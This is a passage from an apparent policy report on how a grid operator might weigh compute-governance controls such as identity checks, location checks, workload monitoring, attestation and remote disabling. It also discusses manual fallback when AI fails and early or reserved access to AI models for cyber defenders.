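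Both models are below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten years of weekly retraining would use about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the threshold, and the supplier's model is at about a quarter of it. The threshold therefore places no burden on the operator and provides no new evidence about either model. The adviser may well be high-risk under the EU's rules on use, because bad advice on dispatch could contribute to a blackout. Managers could miss this if they take "below the threshold" to mean "low risk". The operator should ask its supplier for the documents those rules require.

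**Customer identification.** If the cloud provider verifies the operator's legal identity, an attacker will find it harder to open an account in the operator's name. The provider could also record that the account supports the grid, so its staff would know to call before suspending the account. But a mistaken match with a sanctions list could lock the operator out. Verification also adds some paperwork and delays new accounts, so the operator should set up a standby account with a second provider before it needs one. For the isolated chips, the seller would check the buyer's identity once.

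**Location check.** A ping could support the provider's promise that the forecasting model runs in or near Frankfurt, but location is weak evidence that the service is secure. In *Cloudbusting*, Brackett (2025) argues that governments deciding whether to trust a cloud service should not start with location and should prefer criteria that verifiably improve security. Location rules can also make it harder to recover from a failure. If the operator's contract allowed the model to run only in Frankfurt, the provider could not move it when that site failed.

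Chips isolated from outside networks cannot respond to a ping that checks their location, so an inspector would have to visit. The main benefit would go to American officials looking for smuggled chips, since the operator already knows where its own are. The operator would have to vet and escort the inspector, and the control centre's location would appear in a foreign government's records. The operator could avoid this by buying chips from another country, but it would have few suppliers to choose from.

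**Workload monitoring.** Retraining the forecasting model on eight H100s takes about an hour at 40% utilisation. Monitoring software could correctly flag this as training, but the training is harmless, so the verifier would also need to consider the number of chips and how long they ran. Monitoring might benefit the operator by revealing an intruder running something else on its chips. The operator could get the same benefit by installing its own meter at the control centre and keeping the readings in the building.

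A false alarm would do the most harm during a storm, when staff might run hundreds of unusual forecasts. If the provider paused the account to investigate, the operator would lose forecasts that the grid needed. The operator would also need to record its normal work again each time it changed a model, which takes staff time and could delay updates.

**Attestation** is the control that helps the operator most. Before sending grid data to Frankfurt, the operator could check that a protected area of the machine had loaded the approved software and model. If confidential computing slowed training by 10% to 13%, as in Asad and Grunseid's tests, the weekly run would take six to eight minutes longer. At the control centre, a separate machine could hold the approved hashes and check the adviser against them each time it started.

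Attestation can also reject a legitimate update if nobody has added it to the list, so the operator should decide in advance how to respond. Since staff can dispatch power without the adviser, a sensible choice would be to return to the last approved version and investigate. Attestation also limits the operator to chips that support it, and it cannot show that the forecast is accurate.

**Remote disabling** adds almost nothing to the operator's own trust in its models. It lets someone outside the organisation stop the chips if a thief or an intruder misuses them. But even all 16 chips, at 40% utilisation, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold.

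A licence that runs out during an emergency would be a serious new failure. Suppose each isolated chip has a licence for 10²¹ FLOP, which staff must renew by hand. The adviser is mostly idle and averages 2% of the chip's peak speed, so a licence lasts about 19 months. In an emergency, staff might run simulations around the clock at 40% of peak speed. A licence with a tenth of its operations left would then run out in about three days, so licences of this kind are most likely to expire when the operator is busiest. A licence that expired on a fixed date would be easier to plan for. The operator would also have to pay for compatible chips and keep spare licences on site, and the spares would partly defeat the purpose of a short licence.

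If regulators left the choice to the operator, it would probably pay for attestation, accept identity checks and seek an exemption from remote disabling.

### Returning to manual operation

Operators need a way to work without their AI when something fails, whatever the cause. CISA and its partners advise them to design AI-enabled processes that can return to ordinary automation or manual control. They also recommend deciding in advance how poor the system's output must become before staff switch it off.

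In the grid example, staff could estimate demand from yesterday's figures, adjusted for the weather, and choose power stations from a standard list. This would probably waste fuel and require larger reserves of generating capacity, but the power could stay on. A bank would find it harder to rely on staff. If it processes ten million card payments a day and each person can check one a minute, it would need about 21,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Its realistic fallback is a simpler set of automatic rules that runs somewhere else.

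Manual fallback also depends on staff keeping skills they rarely use. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode those skills, and recommend training staff to check its output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor. ARI cites a review of 74 studies that found people supervise less carefully once an automated system has given them an answer. Regular drills with the AI switched off would test for both problems and show how long staff can work without it. That matters because an outage may last hours, as at AWS in 2025, or months, as in the Emirates after the Iranian strikes.

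Grid operators that use cloud services also depend on data centres that themselves need electricity. ARI notes that most AI data centres have only short-term backup power, and that a data centre with power still cannot provide a service if its fibre links are cut. The forecasting model could therefore be unavailable while staff are trying to restart the grid after a long blackout, so the restart plan should work without it.

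### Early access and reserved compute for defenders

AI could also help operators defend themselves, especially if they get capable models before attackers do. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, giving only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. They used it to secure their software. According to ARI, Anthropic says the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. ARI warns that hospitals and utilities must now fix newly discovered flaws quickly.

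Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, for general use on 9 June (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). The selected organisations therefore had about nine weeks' head start. That is long compared with the time many attackers need to exploit a flaw after its disclosure. Brackett cites a Google Cloud report that found an average of five days, down from 32.

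Nine weeks is short for an operator that can update its control systems only during an annual shutdown. If shutdowns were spread evenly over the year, only about one in six of these operators would have a shutdown in that time. The others would need temporary protection, such as disconnecting a vulnerable device from outside networks.

Many operators could not use early access well. A small water company may have no one who can examine software, and usually cannot change its suppliers' code. It would gain more if the companies that make its control systems received the model first and sent it tested fixes. Each additional recipient increases the risk that someone will leak or misuse the model, and the benefit is still uncertain. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding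 them.

A government could also carry out Sastry and colleagues' idea of steering compute towards defensive projects by reserving some for defenders. An investigation that used a million tokens would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP with a model that needed 10¹⁴ FLOP for a short answer. Even a modest reserve of 1,000 H100s could complete about 170,000 such investigations a day at 40% utilisation. Inference often uses chips less efficiently than that, but even a tenth as many investigations would probably overwhelm the people who have to check the results and repair the software. Funding those people may therefore do more good than buying more chips.

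The reserve could also replace cloud services in an emergency. 1,000 H100s could support 125 operators like the one in the example, at eight chips each. Brackett warns that when compute is scarce, customers may overlook security to get access quickly, and a reserve would reduce that pressure after a large outage. The chips would cost about $34 million at the H100's release price, excluding buildings, power and staff. Researchers could use them in normal times if they agreed to stop at short notice. The reserve would have to be on a different provider's network and in a different region from the services it backs up. Operators would need to install and test their models there before an emergency.
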